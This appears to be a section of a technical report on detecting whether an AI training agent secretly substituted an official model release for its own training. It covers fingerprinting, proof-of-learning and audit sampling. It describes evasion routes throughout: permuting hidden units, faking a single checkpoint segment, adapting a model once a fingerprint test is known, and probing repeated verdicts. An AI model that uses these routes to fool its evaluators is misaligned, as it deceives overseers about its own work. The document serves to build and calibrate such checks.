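A company that has copied a rival's model wants the copy to look unrelated to the original, but a training agent's submission has to look like a descendant of the assigned base model. If the agent shuffled the hidden units of the official release, the submission's plain similarity to the base would drop sharply, while an invariant would still show that the two were related. Ordinary fine-tuning does not produce this mismatch, because it leaves the units where they are. Converting a model between file formats can rearrange some attention weights, so the evaluator would have to rule that out before treating the mismatch as a sign of disguise.

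Shuffling would also disrupt the weight-difference analysis that separates honest fine-tuning from a reused official release, because that analysis subtracts the base model's weights entry by entry. The evaluator would first have to put the units back in the base model's order. This should be feasible when the submission is close to the base, because each unit will still have nearly the same weights as its counterpart. Thakur and Khoury tested an existing alignment method, Re-Basin, with an extension for rescaling. It perfectly separated related from unrelated networks under every rearrangement they tried, but they did not check whether it restores the weights accurately enough to measure a small difference from the base.

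The invariants are too coarse to distinguish models derived from the same base. In *SELF*, the official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a distance of 0.633 from its base, and a version fine-tuned for medicine has a distance of 0.683 from that base. A third version, altered to stop it refusing requests, matches the official release's distance to four decimal places. Subspace alignment, the finer score in *Who Built This Model?*, does separate some models with a shared base, but it compares the directions of singular vectors, which change when someone reorders a matrix's rows. A model with reordered rows could look as if it had been through very heavy training.

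An agent could also try to remove the official release's contribution from the weight difference. Unrelated further training would not do this, because it leaves the projection *a* close to 1. To lower *a*, the agent would have to move the weights back towards the base, at least in the direction of the official change, and would presumably lose some of the ability added by the developer's post-training. None of these papers measures this loss. They test attacks meant to hide any shared ancestry, which an agent submitting the official release does not need to do.

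## What can a model's behaviour show, and when does it mislead?

Behavioural tests compare models' outputs, not their weights. Someone who can only query a model has to rely on these tests. An evaluator who has the submitted weights may still want behavioural evidence as well, especially if the weights are hard to compare. For example, an agent may have added or removed layers, so that the matrices no longer line up with the original's. It may also have reordered the hidden units, which does not affect a behavioural test.

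Two models can behave alike even if neither is a copy of the other. They may have been trained on the same text, or one may have been trained on the other's answers.

### Agreement on the next word

The simplest statistic is how often two models continue a text the same way. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used other language models to write unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". They avoided openings like "To be or not to", which nearly every model completes identically. Each model being compared then gives its most likely next token for each prompt. If the suspect and a candidate parent agree on *k* of *T* prompts, their agreement is *μ* = *k*/*T*.

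Unrelated models also agree fairly often. In a collection of small pretrained models, the average agreement was 33%, and two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64% of prompts. The test therefore also measures the suspect's agreement *μᵢ* with several control models, which resemble the candidate parent in purpose but are not the suspect's ancestors. A standard test for comparing two proportions then gives, for each control,

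*z* = (*μ* − *μᵢ*) / √(2*m*(1 − *m*) / *T*),

where *m* is the average of the two agreement rates. The larger *z* is, the less likely it is that the gap comes from the luck of which prompts were drawn.

The candidate counts as the parent only if it beats every control. Each comparison could produce a positive result by chance, so the Holm–Bonferroni procedure sets stricter limits on the p-values. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

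Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test identified the parents of 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct.

Tests with more prompts identified more parents but also gave more wrong answers, which is unusual for a statistical test. Suppose that a suspect agrees with an unrelated candidate on 42% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%, because the candidate's training data was slightly more like the suspect's. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.18 and the test correctly finds no evidence of descent. With 10,000 prompts, the same difference gives a p-value of 0.002, and the test wrongly indicates descent.

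The result also depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct answers fell to 55% in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied one. For example, if all the controls are general-purpose models, any two coding models will look related.

An evaluator can use fewer queries by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree. Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 candidates for each prompt they kept, and 500 prompts chosen this way worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

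When one possible parent was named in advance, nearly all of the test's positive answers were correct. An evaluator of training agents is in a similar position, but the wrong parents in this experiment were picked at random from the collection. The better-documented of the two collections had ten possible parents and never included both a base model and its own official release, so results from it can't show whether the test can tell those two apart.

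### Preferences between two words

LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, gets more information from each prompt by designing it for one particular model. It takes two words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", and asks the model to output a random word. It then adds 20 tokens of apparently meaningless text and adjusts them until the base model slightly prefers one of the two words.

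The preference is deliberately slight, because an unrelated model is unlikely to be balanced at the same point. But the preferred word must also be more likely than all the words outside the pair combined. Otherwise a little further training could make a third word the most likely, which would make the comparison meaningless.

The full test uses 300 such prompts and measures the share on which the suspect has the same preference as the base model. To set the threshold, the researchers measured this share for 13 unrelated models and took the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations. For instance, if the unrelated models averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold would be 58.2%. About 5% of unrelated models would exceed such a threshold if their scores were normally distributed.

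If the suspect's service reports probabilities, 300 queries are enough. If it returns only text, the tester asks each question 100 times and counts the words, for a total of 30,000 queries.

The researchers built fingerprints for five base models and tested them on 463 post-trained and 230 quantized models. When the test used output probabilities, it identified 90–97% of the post-trained descendants and 88–96% of the quantized ones. When it used only text, it identified 87–96% and 81–98%, respectively. In every case, it wrongly matched at most 1.5% of the unrelated models. It also recognised 64 of 70 merged models that included Llama-3-8B.

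The researchers attribute most of the misses to damage from later training. This explanation fits Mistral-7B, whose missed descendants had lost an average of about 20 percentage points on the worst-affected of three general benchmarks. It fits DeepSeek's small distilled model less well, since its missed descendants had lost only 5 or 6 points.

### Shared wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares models' decisions instead of their wording. A chat format or a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) can change how a model phrases an answer without changing the answer. Stemma therefore uses multiple-choice questions and records only which option the model picks.

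Correct answers are weak evidence that one model was derived from another, because capable models share them. Stemma relies instead on distinctive mistakes that two models share. It begins with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and asks the source model each one four times, with the four options in a different order each time. It keeps a question if the source usually picks the same wrong option and an unrelated model usually doesn't. It then ranks these questions by how confidently the source makes the mistake and how rarely the unrelated model does, and selects the top 40.

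The suspect model answers the 40 questions in all four orders, which gives 160 answers. The score is the share of these answers that match the source model's usual choice. In one example, the official release of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its base model on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B agreed with that base model on 10, about what random guessing among four options would give. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21, so selecting the questions widened the gap between the two models from 11 questions to 29.

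The main experiment covered 56 models in seven groups, each consisting of a pretrained model and seven models derived from it. It used 770 pairs of these models, 98 of them related. A random related pair scored higher than a random unrelated one 96.7% of the time. With a threshold that classified at most 1% of unrelated pairs as related, Stemma found 86 of the 98 related pairs.

The table compares the three tests. The figures come from different collections of models, so they don't show which test is best.

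| | Next-word agreement | LLMPrint | Stemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Share of prompts with the same next token | Share of word preferences in common | Share of answers matching the source's mistakes |
| Queries to the suspect | 3,000, or 500 selected ones | 300 with probabilities, 30,000 without | 160, plus some to choose a question format |
| Models tested | Over 600 | 693 suspects, five base models | 56, in 770 pairs |
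| Related models found | 80–90% | 81–98% | 88% |
| Errors | 5–10% of positive answers wrong | 0–1.5% of unrelated models matched | At most 1% of unrelated pairs matched |

Zhang and colleagues also ran the other two tests on their own collection. Next-word agreement did no better than guessing when the source, a base model, received plain text and most suspects received a chat format. When every model received plain text, it ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma (98.8% against 96.5%), although Stemma found more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate (90% against 82%). An evaluator with the weights can choose the format for every model, so the simpler test may be good enough. The comparison with LLMPrint is less informative because they ran LLMPrint with a third of the prompts and a fifth of the optimisation steps to save computing time.

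### Models that learned from the same text

Shared training data can make independently trained models look related. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models the same 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and listed each model's 20 most likely next tokens, read from a layer near the end of the network. To compare two models, they divided the number of tokens their lists shared by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, then averaged this over the prompts. Two lists with ten tokens in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

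| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Similarity after subtracting chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its own base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The first row compares three sizes of Pythia, which share no weights but were trained on the same text in the same order. The second row compares three of DeepSeek's R1 distillations with the Qwen or Llama models they were fine-tuned from. The Pythia models look more alike than the distillations and their bases do.

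Three pairs are too few to show which relationship generally gives the higher score. The three distillations scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29, and most of the gap between the two rows disappears once chance overlap is subtracted. But the effect of shared data extends beyond the Pythia models. After the correction, three other groups of models trained on the same text collection scored between 0.35 and 0.43 against Pythia, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. These groups came from a different project, used a different type of network, or had a different developer and vocabulary.

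Shared knowledge of the right answers doesn't explain this either. Two Pythia models already had a corrected similarity of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when the correct answer appeared among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts.

Lighter training leaves models much closer to their parents. Two official Qwen2.5 releases had similarities of 0.76 and 0.81 to their base models, well above the scores for the Pythia pairs. In this collection, a score near 0.8 is fairly good evidence of shared weights, but 0.4 or 0.5 could come from shared data alone. Shared data is less of a problem when comparing weights, since Zhu and colleagues' exact test found no relationship between two OLMo models trained on identical data.

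Training agents often use the same public datasets, so two honest submissions may well resemble each other or another team's published model. That resemblance could look like copying if the evaluator used only unrelated general-purpose models as controls. Better controls would be models the evaluator trained from the assigned base on the same public data.

### Close relatives

A behavioural test may identify the right model family but pick the wrong model within it. Wu, Zhao and Chen ranked 33 candidate parents for each of five R1 distillations. The true base model ranked first for one distillation and second for the other four.

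For two of the five, the official instruct release of the same base ranked first in similarity. The 32-billion-weight Qwen distillation had a similarity of 0.58 to the official release and 0.57 to the base, and the Llama distillation had similarities of 0.32 and 0.29. DeepSeek had started from the base model both times. If a training agent had produced these models, an evaluator who trusted the ranking would have wrongly accused it of starting from the official release.

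This is probably because post-training pushes models in similar directions, whoever does it. A model that the agent trained itself may therefore grow more similar to the official release just by becoming a better assistant.

The other behavioural tests have not addressed this choice. Stemma's experiment counts Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B, the two models in the Kimi K2.5 case, as a related pair. A high score between them would therefore be correct in that experiment, but an honest submission should also score highly against the base.

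An evaluator could instead select questions on which the base and the official release give different answers, then check which of the two the submission follows. This comparison would be more relevant, but the R1 distillations show why it needs calibration. The evaluator would again have to train some models honestly, to measure how far honest training normally moves a model towards the official release. Until that is done, it would be safer to report a set of possible parents than to name one.

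### Distillation and copying

An agent that trains its model on another model's outputs teaches it to behave like that model, so a behavioural test may show a match even if the agent copied no weights.

Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for this effect by comparing the first words of 13 models' answers with those of DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1. The Llama model distilled from R1 agreed with V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the undistilled Llama model. But Qwen3-14B, which was not distilled from R1, agreed on 86%, more than any of the R1 distillations. Distillation moved the Llama model closer to its teacher, but nobody could have picked out the distilled models from the final scores alone.

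Behavioural tests generally can't distinguish distillation from copying, because both make the suspect model respond more like the source. Examining the weights often distinguishes them, because a distilled model keeps the internal arrangement of the model it started from, as the R1 distillation in *Who Built This Model?* did.

The table applies this to a training agent that must start from Qwen3-4B-Base. Its entries are expectations based on the experiments so far, not measurements of submissions.

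| Submission | Behaviour | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the official release | Matches the official release | Contain the whole official weight difference |
| Base trained on the official release's outputs | May closely resemble the official release | Descend from the base, with a different weight difference |
| Copy of a model from another family | Matches that model | Do not descend from the base |
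| Base trained on that other model's outputs | May closely resemble that model | Descend from the base |

A test of descent easily separates the last two rows. The first two need the weight-difference comparison, because the official release and the student started from the same base. The student's weight difference may point partly in the same direction as the official one, but it should not contain the whole official difference, whereas a copy's does.

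Agents are sometimes allowed to use distilled data, as they were in *RSI-Master* and *Athanor*. A model trained on that data would be expected to behave like one of its teachers even in an honest run, so an evaluator who treated the match as proof of substitution would penalise an agent that had followed the rules.

Low false positive rates aren't conclusive, because they depend on which models the researchers tested. Stemma's collection includes six distilled models, which Zhang and colleagues grouped by starting model rather than by teacher. Most of the six have names that suggest DeepSeek teachers, but none of the 14 source models came from DeepSeek. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether a student would be mistaken for a copy of its teacher.

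Other researchers study distillation separately. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the fact that models usually assign higher probability to text they were trained on to look for training on a particular model's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data.

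*Poster* (2026), a short study of the same problem, compared distilled models, which had learned from a teacher's written reasoning, with independent models, which had learned from reference answers. Single examples barely distinguished the two groups, but combining the evidence from a set of examples separated them perfectly, with 50 models in each group. Training on paraphrased text made the groups harder to distinguish until the researchers switched to reference models that had also been distilled from paraphrases.

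These tests could support an agent's claim that it used a particular teacher. They would not rule out copying, because a copy of the teacher would presumably also assign high probability to the teacher's text. The evaluator would still have to look at the weights.

### Ordinary changes

Behavioural tests still work fairly well after changes that weren't meant to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues ran seven official releases under 11 alternative settings, including system prompts, role-play, instructions to reason step by step, retrieved documents and different amounts of randomness. At a 1% false positive rate, Stemma found 157 of 168 related pairs (93.5%). None of these settings changed the weights, so the result doesn't cover further training.

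Fine-tuning disrupts a test more when it targets the behaviour the test measures. An agent that honestly trains a model for GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, may correct some of the mistakes that Stemma relies on. The score would then be low only because the training had worked.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, also changes its behaviour slightly. In *TokenPrint*, an eight-bit copy of a distilled Qwen model had a similarity of 0.92 to the original, and a four-bit copy had 0.85. A four-bit copy of an official Qwen2.5 release had a similarity of 0.82, barely above the 0.81 between an official release and its base. A similarity of about 0.82 could therefore come from a compressed copy or from a closely related model.

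An unmodified copy is much easier to detect. Comparing the same model with itself at two levels of numerical precision gave a similarity of 0.98. A submission that close to the official release would be very hard to explain as ten hours of separate training, even if the agent had reordered all the hidden units. In this one case, behaviour alone can be strong evidence of copying. Once the agent trains or merges the copied model, the similarity can fall into a range that distillation or shared data could also explain.

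### What an evader knows about the test

A model's owner can also try to change the particular responses that a test checks. Nikolić and colleagues leave this out of their study, and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to avoid Stemma. The LLMPrint researchers tested it on descendants of Llama-3-8B that their method had originally caught, and found that the result depended almost entirely on what the evader knew.

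| The evader knew | Suspects still caught |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts, word pairs and settings | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| The general method only | 96.7% |

In the middle row, the evader escaped detection five times out of six without having seen the word pairs or the finished prompts, although the researchers describe these results as showing strong robustness. The published paper gives the settings and the opening instruction, and the code is public. An evaluator who ran LLMPrint with its default settings would therefore be closer to the middle row than to the last one, even with newly generated word pairs.

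Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten published fingerprinting schemes and found that a determined adversary could evade most of them completely while keeping the model useful.

### Keeping tests secret and renewing them

An evaluator should therefore keep the questions secret, along with any settings that would let an agent generate similar ones. This is easier with a submitted model than with a rival's online service, where every query reveals part of the test to the operator. The evaluator can run the submitted model on a separate machine after the agent has finished, so nothing about the test has to enter the agent's workspace.

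Secrecy can still fail over time. Agents with internet access can read published tests, and later models may have learned from them. An agent that can submit repeatedly and see each verdict can also learn which changes help it pass, even if it never sees the questions. A test that has appeared in a public report or a dispute should not decide later cases.

The time needed to replace a test varies widely. Building a new Stemma fingerprint took about four and a half minutes on one graphics processor, and checking a suspect took 38 seconds. LLMPrint needed about 60 hours on one processor to build 300 prompts for Llama-3-8B, although several processors can share the work. Once the prompts exist, checking a suspect takes 14 seconds with probabilities or 28 minutes without them.

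A new Stemma fingerprint generated from MMLU would not be very secret, however, because MMLU's questions are public. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a mixture of question sets or writing private questions. Evaluators of training agents have another reason to do so, because an agent may train on public multiple-choice questions for honest reasons.

Renewing the tests also lets the evaluator keep trying new ones until one produces a match. Publishing a hash before the run prevents this, provided the hash covers the questions, the controls and the threshold.

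## Can a training record prove that the agent did the training?

A model's weights and behaviour can link it to related models, but they don't show who trained it. The training process can leave better evidence, because a model goes through thousands of intermediate versions during training. If the agent saved some of them and recorded how it got from each one to the next, an evaluator can rerun part of the training and compare the results.

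### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced a procedure for this. They had two uses in mind: settling disputes over stolen models, and checking work that a company had sent out to untrusted machines. Training consists of steps, and each step updates the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. In their scheme, the training trace contains:

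- the weights, saved every *k* steps
- a list of the examples in each batch
- a hash of each batch, so that nobody can substitute other data later
- the settings, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If training began from scratch, a statistical test checks whether they look like fresh random numbers. If it began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, which creates a chain of trust. An evaluator of training agents can skip the chain and just check that the first checkpoint's hash matches the assigned base model's. Without this check, an agent could fine-tune the official instruct release and supply a genuine trace of that fine-tuning, even though it started from the wrong model.

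Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and selects the segments with the largest changes. Honest training mostly proceeds in small updates, so an invented checkpoint is likely to show up as a large one. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, runs the *k* recorded steps on the recorded batches, and compares the result *W*′ with the next saved checkpoint *W*. The segment passes if

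‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is a threshold that the verifier sets in advance. The last checkpoint also has to be the model that the agent submitted.

### Why identical training gives different weights

The threshold is necessary because repeating a training step with the same data and settings usually gives slightly different weights. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

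A graphics processor splits long sums into many parts, and different models of processor split and combine them differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other reasons why machines can get different results from the same calculation. Some machines round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Machines can also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

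These differences build up because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights, batches and settings. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained from different random starts. The error was 0.001 for a single step and 0.955 for the whole run of about 78,000 steps, so the repeated model ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated one.

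The verifier therefore has to restart from a saved checkpoint for each segment. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, kept the error well below the distance between unrelated models. The threshold has to fall between the largest error that hardware causes in honest training and the distance between unrelated models. It needs to be recalibrated for each combination of model, hardware and segment length.

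That upper limit is much too generous for fine-tuning, because all the fine-tuned versions of a base model are close together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a better scale, the movement within the segment itself. If *V* is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, the relative error is

‖*W*′ − *W*‖ / ½(‖*W*′ − *V*‖ + ‖*W* − *V*‖).

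An exact repetition scores 0, and the highest possible score is 2. If a segment moved the weights by 0.030 and repeating it produced weights 0.0015 away from the saved ones, the relative error would be about 5%.

### Making training repeatable

A false checkpoint can also pass a threshold if it is only slightly wrong. If a re-run can reproduce the saved weights bit for bit, the verifier can require an exact match instead.

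Donaghy and colleagues distinguish deterministic training, which gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducible training, which gives the same result on different kinds of hardware. Determinism is enough for an evaluator who can re-run a job on the type of processor that the agent used. Even determinism was hard to achieve in 2021. When Jia and colleagues switched on the deterministic mode in their software, the error over a whole run fell from 0.955 to 0.569 for one image model and hardly changed for another.

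Training is now much easier to reproduce exactly. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned language models of 7, 8 and 14 billion weights with LoRA, then repeated 2,100 steps on matching hardware and software and got identical results at every step. The accuracy of deterministic training was within about a hundredth of a percentage point of ordinary training.

The verifier needs more than the weights to do this. The common optimizer AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Xia and colleagues' checkpoints include these averages, the state of the random number generators, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If each number takes 32 bits, a checkpoint from full fine-tuning of a model with 1.7 billion weights takes about 20 gigabytes, and a hundred take 2 terabytes. For a LoRA adapter with 20 million weights, a hundred checkpoints would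 take about 24 gigabytes.

Determinism also slows training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the complete recording system added 13% to the running time with short training texts and 50% with texts four times as long. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, which is closer in size to those in PostTrainBench, it added between 18% and 79%. At 79%, an agent with ten hours could do only as much training as it could otherwise do in 5.6 hours. An evaluator who required deterministic training would need to allow more time or accept lower scores.

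Xia and colleagues also tested a complete audit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and planted three faults: a false loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training examples) at step 19, a false update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The system hashed the record of each step and linked the hashes in a chain so that nobody could edit the record afterwards. It then drew ten steps at random to check. The verifier accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the re-run gave 0.085. Training took about six minutes and verification about two and a half. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 found the other two faults.

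Full reproducibility across hardware takes more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can exactly reproduce any of its roughly 81,000 training steps on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics card or an Apple computer. Their software builds on RepOps, a library described in *Verde* (2025) that fixes the order of every sum. Training this way was about five times slower than with optimized standard software. *Hawkeye* (2026) leaves the training software unchanged and reproduces the graphics processor's rounding on an ordinary processor. It matched large matrix multiplications every time, as long as the verifier knew which graphics processor had done the original work. Large developers have also begun to remove the noise. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system for DeepSeek-V4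 is deterministic from end to end.

Other researchers have designed systems for customers who are not allowed to see the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-runs selected blocks of a fine-tuning job inside a sealed area of the provider's processor and accepts small rounding differences. *VeriLoRA* (2025) produces a cryptographic proof that each LoRA step was correct without revealing the weights or the data. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step, so a run of 1,000 steps would need 34 to 69 hours. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that proving time by proving only facts about the finished model, such as its loss on chosen text. Those facts would be equally true of a downloaded copy. An evaluator who already has the weights and the data can re-run the steps instead.

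### Whether the model remembers its data

Re-running is slow, so it helps to have cheaper tests that cover every segment. Choi and colleagues developed several while working on a related question: whether a developer has told the truth about its training data. In their formal definition, a trainer reports a dataset along with the trace, and a valid protocol must satisfy

P(accept | true report) ≥ 1 − *e*₁ and P(reject | false report) ≥ 1 − *e*₂,

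with both error rates far below one half. The second condition has to hold against any cheat with a feasible amount of computing power. Proof-of-learning has an easier target, since it only has to stop cheats that cost less than real training. Choi and colleagues don't claim to meet their definition. They offer a set of practical checks that make lying harder.

Two of these checks come from proof-of-learning. The verifier plots the model's loss on held-out text and the distance that the weights moved in each segment, then looks for sudden jumps. The new check relies on memory. Shortly after a model has trained on an example, it predicts that example unusually well. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the measure is

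*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*.

Suppose the held-out loss is 3.21 before a segment and 3.20 after it, while the loss on one of the segment's examples falls from 3.19 to 3.05. *M*, the held-out loss minus the example's loss, then rises from 0.02 to 0.15. If the agent didn't train on that example, *M* should hardly change.

The researchers tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps and saved every 1,000. On average, memorization of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then gradually faded. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, more clearly in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. Testing 1% of the data was enough, so the check takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training.

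The test can also estimate how much of the claimed data the trainer left out. The verifier ranks held-out examples by their rise in *M* and sets a cutoff that 10% of them fall below. If the trainer skipped a whole segment, about 10% of that segment's examples should fall below the cutoff too. If only 2% do, the trainer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate distinguished segments used in full from ones in which the trainer had left out as little as 5% of the data.

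Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. The memory test missed them completely. But adding 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code, produced an unusually large weight change, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem. Smaller additions in a few segments would probably go undetected.

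The experiment most relevant to model substitution joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another. The result resembles the trace of an agent that trains for several hours and then continues from someone else's model. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before it.

Nobody has tested these checks on short fine-tuning runs. Agents often make several passes over small datasets, whereas the main experiments covered a single pass. The effect was still visible in one GPT-2 run with two passes, but it weakened towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell. That is where an evaluator most needs to know whether the submitted model belongs to the trace. The full method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples as it goes and the trainer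 can't commit to the data in advance.

A further problem is that the official instruct release may have been trained on the same public data. If an agent's trace lists a popular collection of worked mathematics problems, the official release may have memorized it just as well.

### The order of the data

Two developers who use the same training data will almost certainly shuffle it differently. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that the order leaves a measurable mark on the model. A model tends to give higher probability to examples that came later in training, because it retains recent examples better than older ones. The title refers to palimpsests, reused parchments that keep traces of older writing under the new.

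The test takes a sample of *n* training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model has no connection to the developer's training run, any correlation is due to chance, so the test gives an exact p-value, as the independence test does. The p-value is exact regardless of what the data contains or how much of it the two developers share.

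Some texts are much easier to predict than others, which hides the effect. The researchers therefore divide each text's probability by its probability under a reference model known to be independent of the run. This reduced the number of examples they needed by a factor of about ten. An evaluator of training agents can use the assigned base model or the official release as the reference, because their developer published both before the shuffle, so neither can depend on it.

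Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models against the order of the original training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose later training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also distinguished two Pythia models trained on almost the same text in different orders, where ordinary comparisons of behaviour can mislead. Another result, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, showed that a commonly used Pythia model had apparently been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one its developers named.

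The same test could link a submission to the agent's log. If the log records the order in which the agent used its examples, the submitted model's probabilities, relative to the base model's, should be slightly higher for later examples than for earlier ones. An official release should show no such trend, even if its developer used all the same examples.

It is not known whether this test would work after ten hours of fine-tuning. The correlations in the experiments were small, between about 0.001 and 0.1, and the researchers compensated by using up to a million text samples per model. An agent's dataset may contain only 20,000 examples, in which case the true correlation has to be about 0.016 for the test to have an even chance of reaching a p-value of 0.01. Fine-tuning might produce a stronger correlation than that because the training is so recent. But many training recipes reduce the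 learning rate almost to zero at the end, so the last examples may affect the model less than those in the middle. Several passes over the data in different orders could weaken the correlation further. In small models trained for up to ten passes, the order of many, but not all, earlier passes was still detectable.

A significant result would show that the logged training contributed to the submission, but not that it produced the whole model. The result would look the same if the agent had run the logged training on the official release instead of the base. A merge would probably pass too, since Kuditipudi and colleagues' collection included averaged models. The evaluator would still need to check the starting weights and measure how much of the official weight difference the submission contains.

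The p-value is also meaningful only if the order is random and fixed in advance. An agent that sorts its examples from easy to hard invalidates the test, even with no intent to cheat, because any model assigns higher probability to easy examples. The simplest solution is for the evaluator to issue a random seed at the start of the run and require the agent to use it to shuffle the data. Choi and colleagues calculate the seed partly from a hash of the dataset, so that changing a single example changes the whole order.

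A new seed also helps to establish who did the training. If another team had published a model with a complete and genuine trace, an agent could submit both, and every re-run would succeed. But that team can't have shuffled its data with a seed that didn't exist yet. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle in a system that pays strangers to train models. Each seed is calculated partly from the trainer's identity, so one trainer can't claim another's work.

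### How many segments to check

Zhao and colleagues also measured how long random checks take. They trained small image models in 1,000 stages, and each verifier re-ran 50 stages chosen at random. Training took 2,782 seconds, and each verifier's checks took 171 seconds, or 6.1% of the training time. Re-running 5% of the stages took slightly more than 5% of the time because some stages needed a second attempt with a different seed. Their system uses five verifiers, so the checks add up to about 31% of the training time.

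In these tests, a trainer that submitted an outside model never succeeded, because none of its stages matched. Trainers that faked only some stages were harder to catch. If a trainer fakes 100 of the 1,000 stages, and re-running a fake stage always exposes it, 50 random checks miss every fake about 0.5% of the time. If the trainer fakes one stage, the checks miss it 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues accept this because faking one stage saves only a thousandth of the work, which isn't worth the risk of losing the payment.

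That reasoning doesn't apply to model substitution, where the agent cheats to get a better model rather than to save work. The agent needs only one false segment, the one in which someone else's weights replace its own.

Consider a ten-hour run saved as 100 segments of six minutes each. If *f* of the *N* segments are false, *s* random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − C(*N* − *f*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

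where C(*N*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* segments from *N*. With a single false segment, this is just *s*/*N*.

| Segments re-run | Computing time | Chance of finding one false segment | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 minutes | 5% | 42% |
| 20 | 2 hours | 20% | 90% |
| 50 | 5 hours | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 hours | 100% | 100% |

Checking five of the 100 segments at random would miss a single swap 19 times out of 20. Looking at the sizes of the weight changes first is far more effective. In the invented case used earlier, the agent's own training moves the weights 0.3 times as far as the official post-training did. Over 100 segments, that is between 0.003 times that distance per segment, if the changes all point in the same direction, and 0.03 times, if their directions are unrelated. Replacing the agent's model with the official release moves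 the weights 1.04 times that distance, or 35 to 350 times as far as a normal segment. The evaluator can find this jump by subtracting saved files, without any training. Re-running that one segment then takes six minutes and gives a relative error of about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

Mixing in 20% of the official weights would also stand out, because it would move the agent's model by 0.21, which is 7 to 70 times the normal distance.

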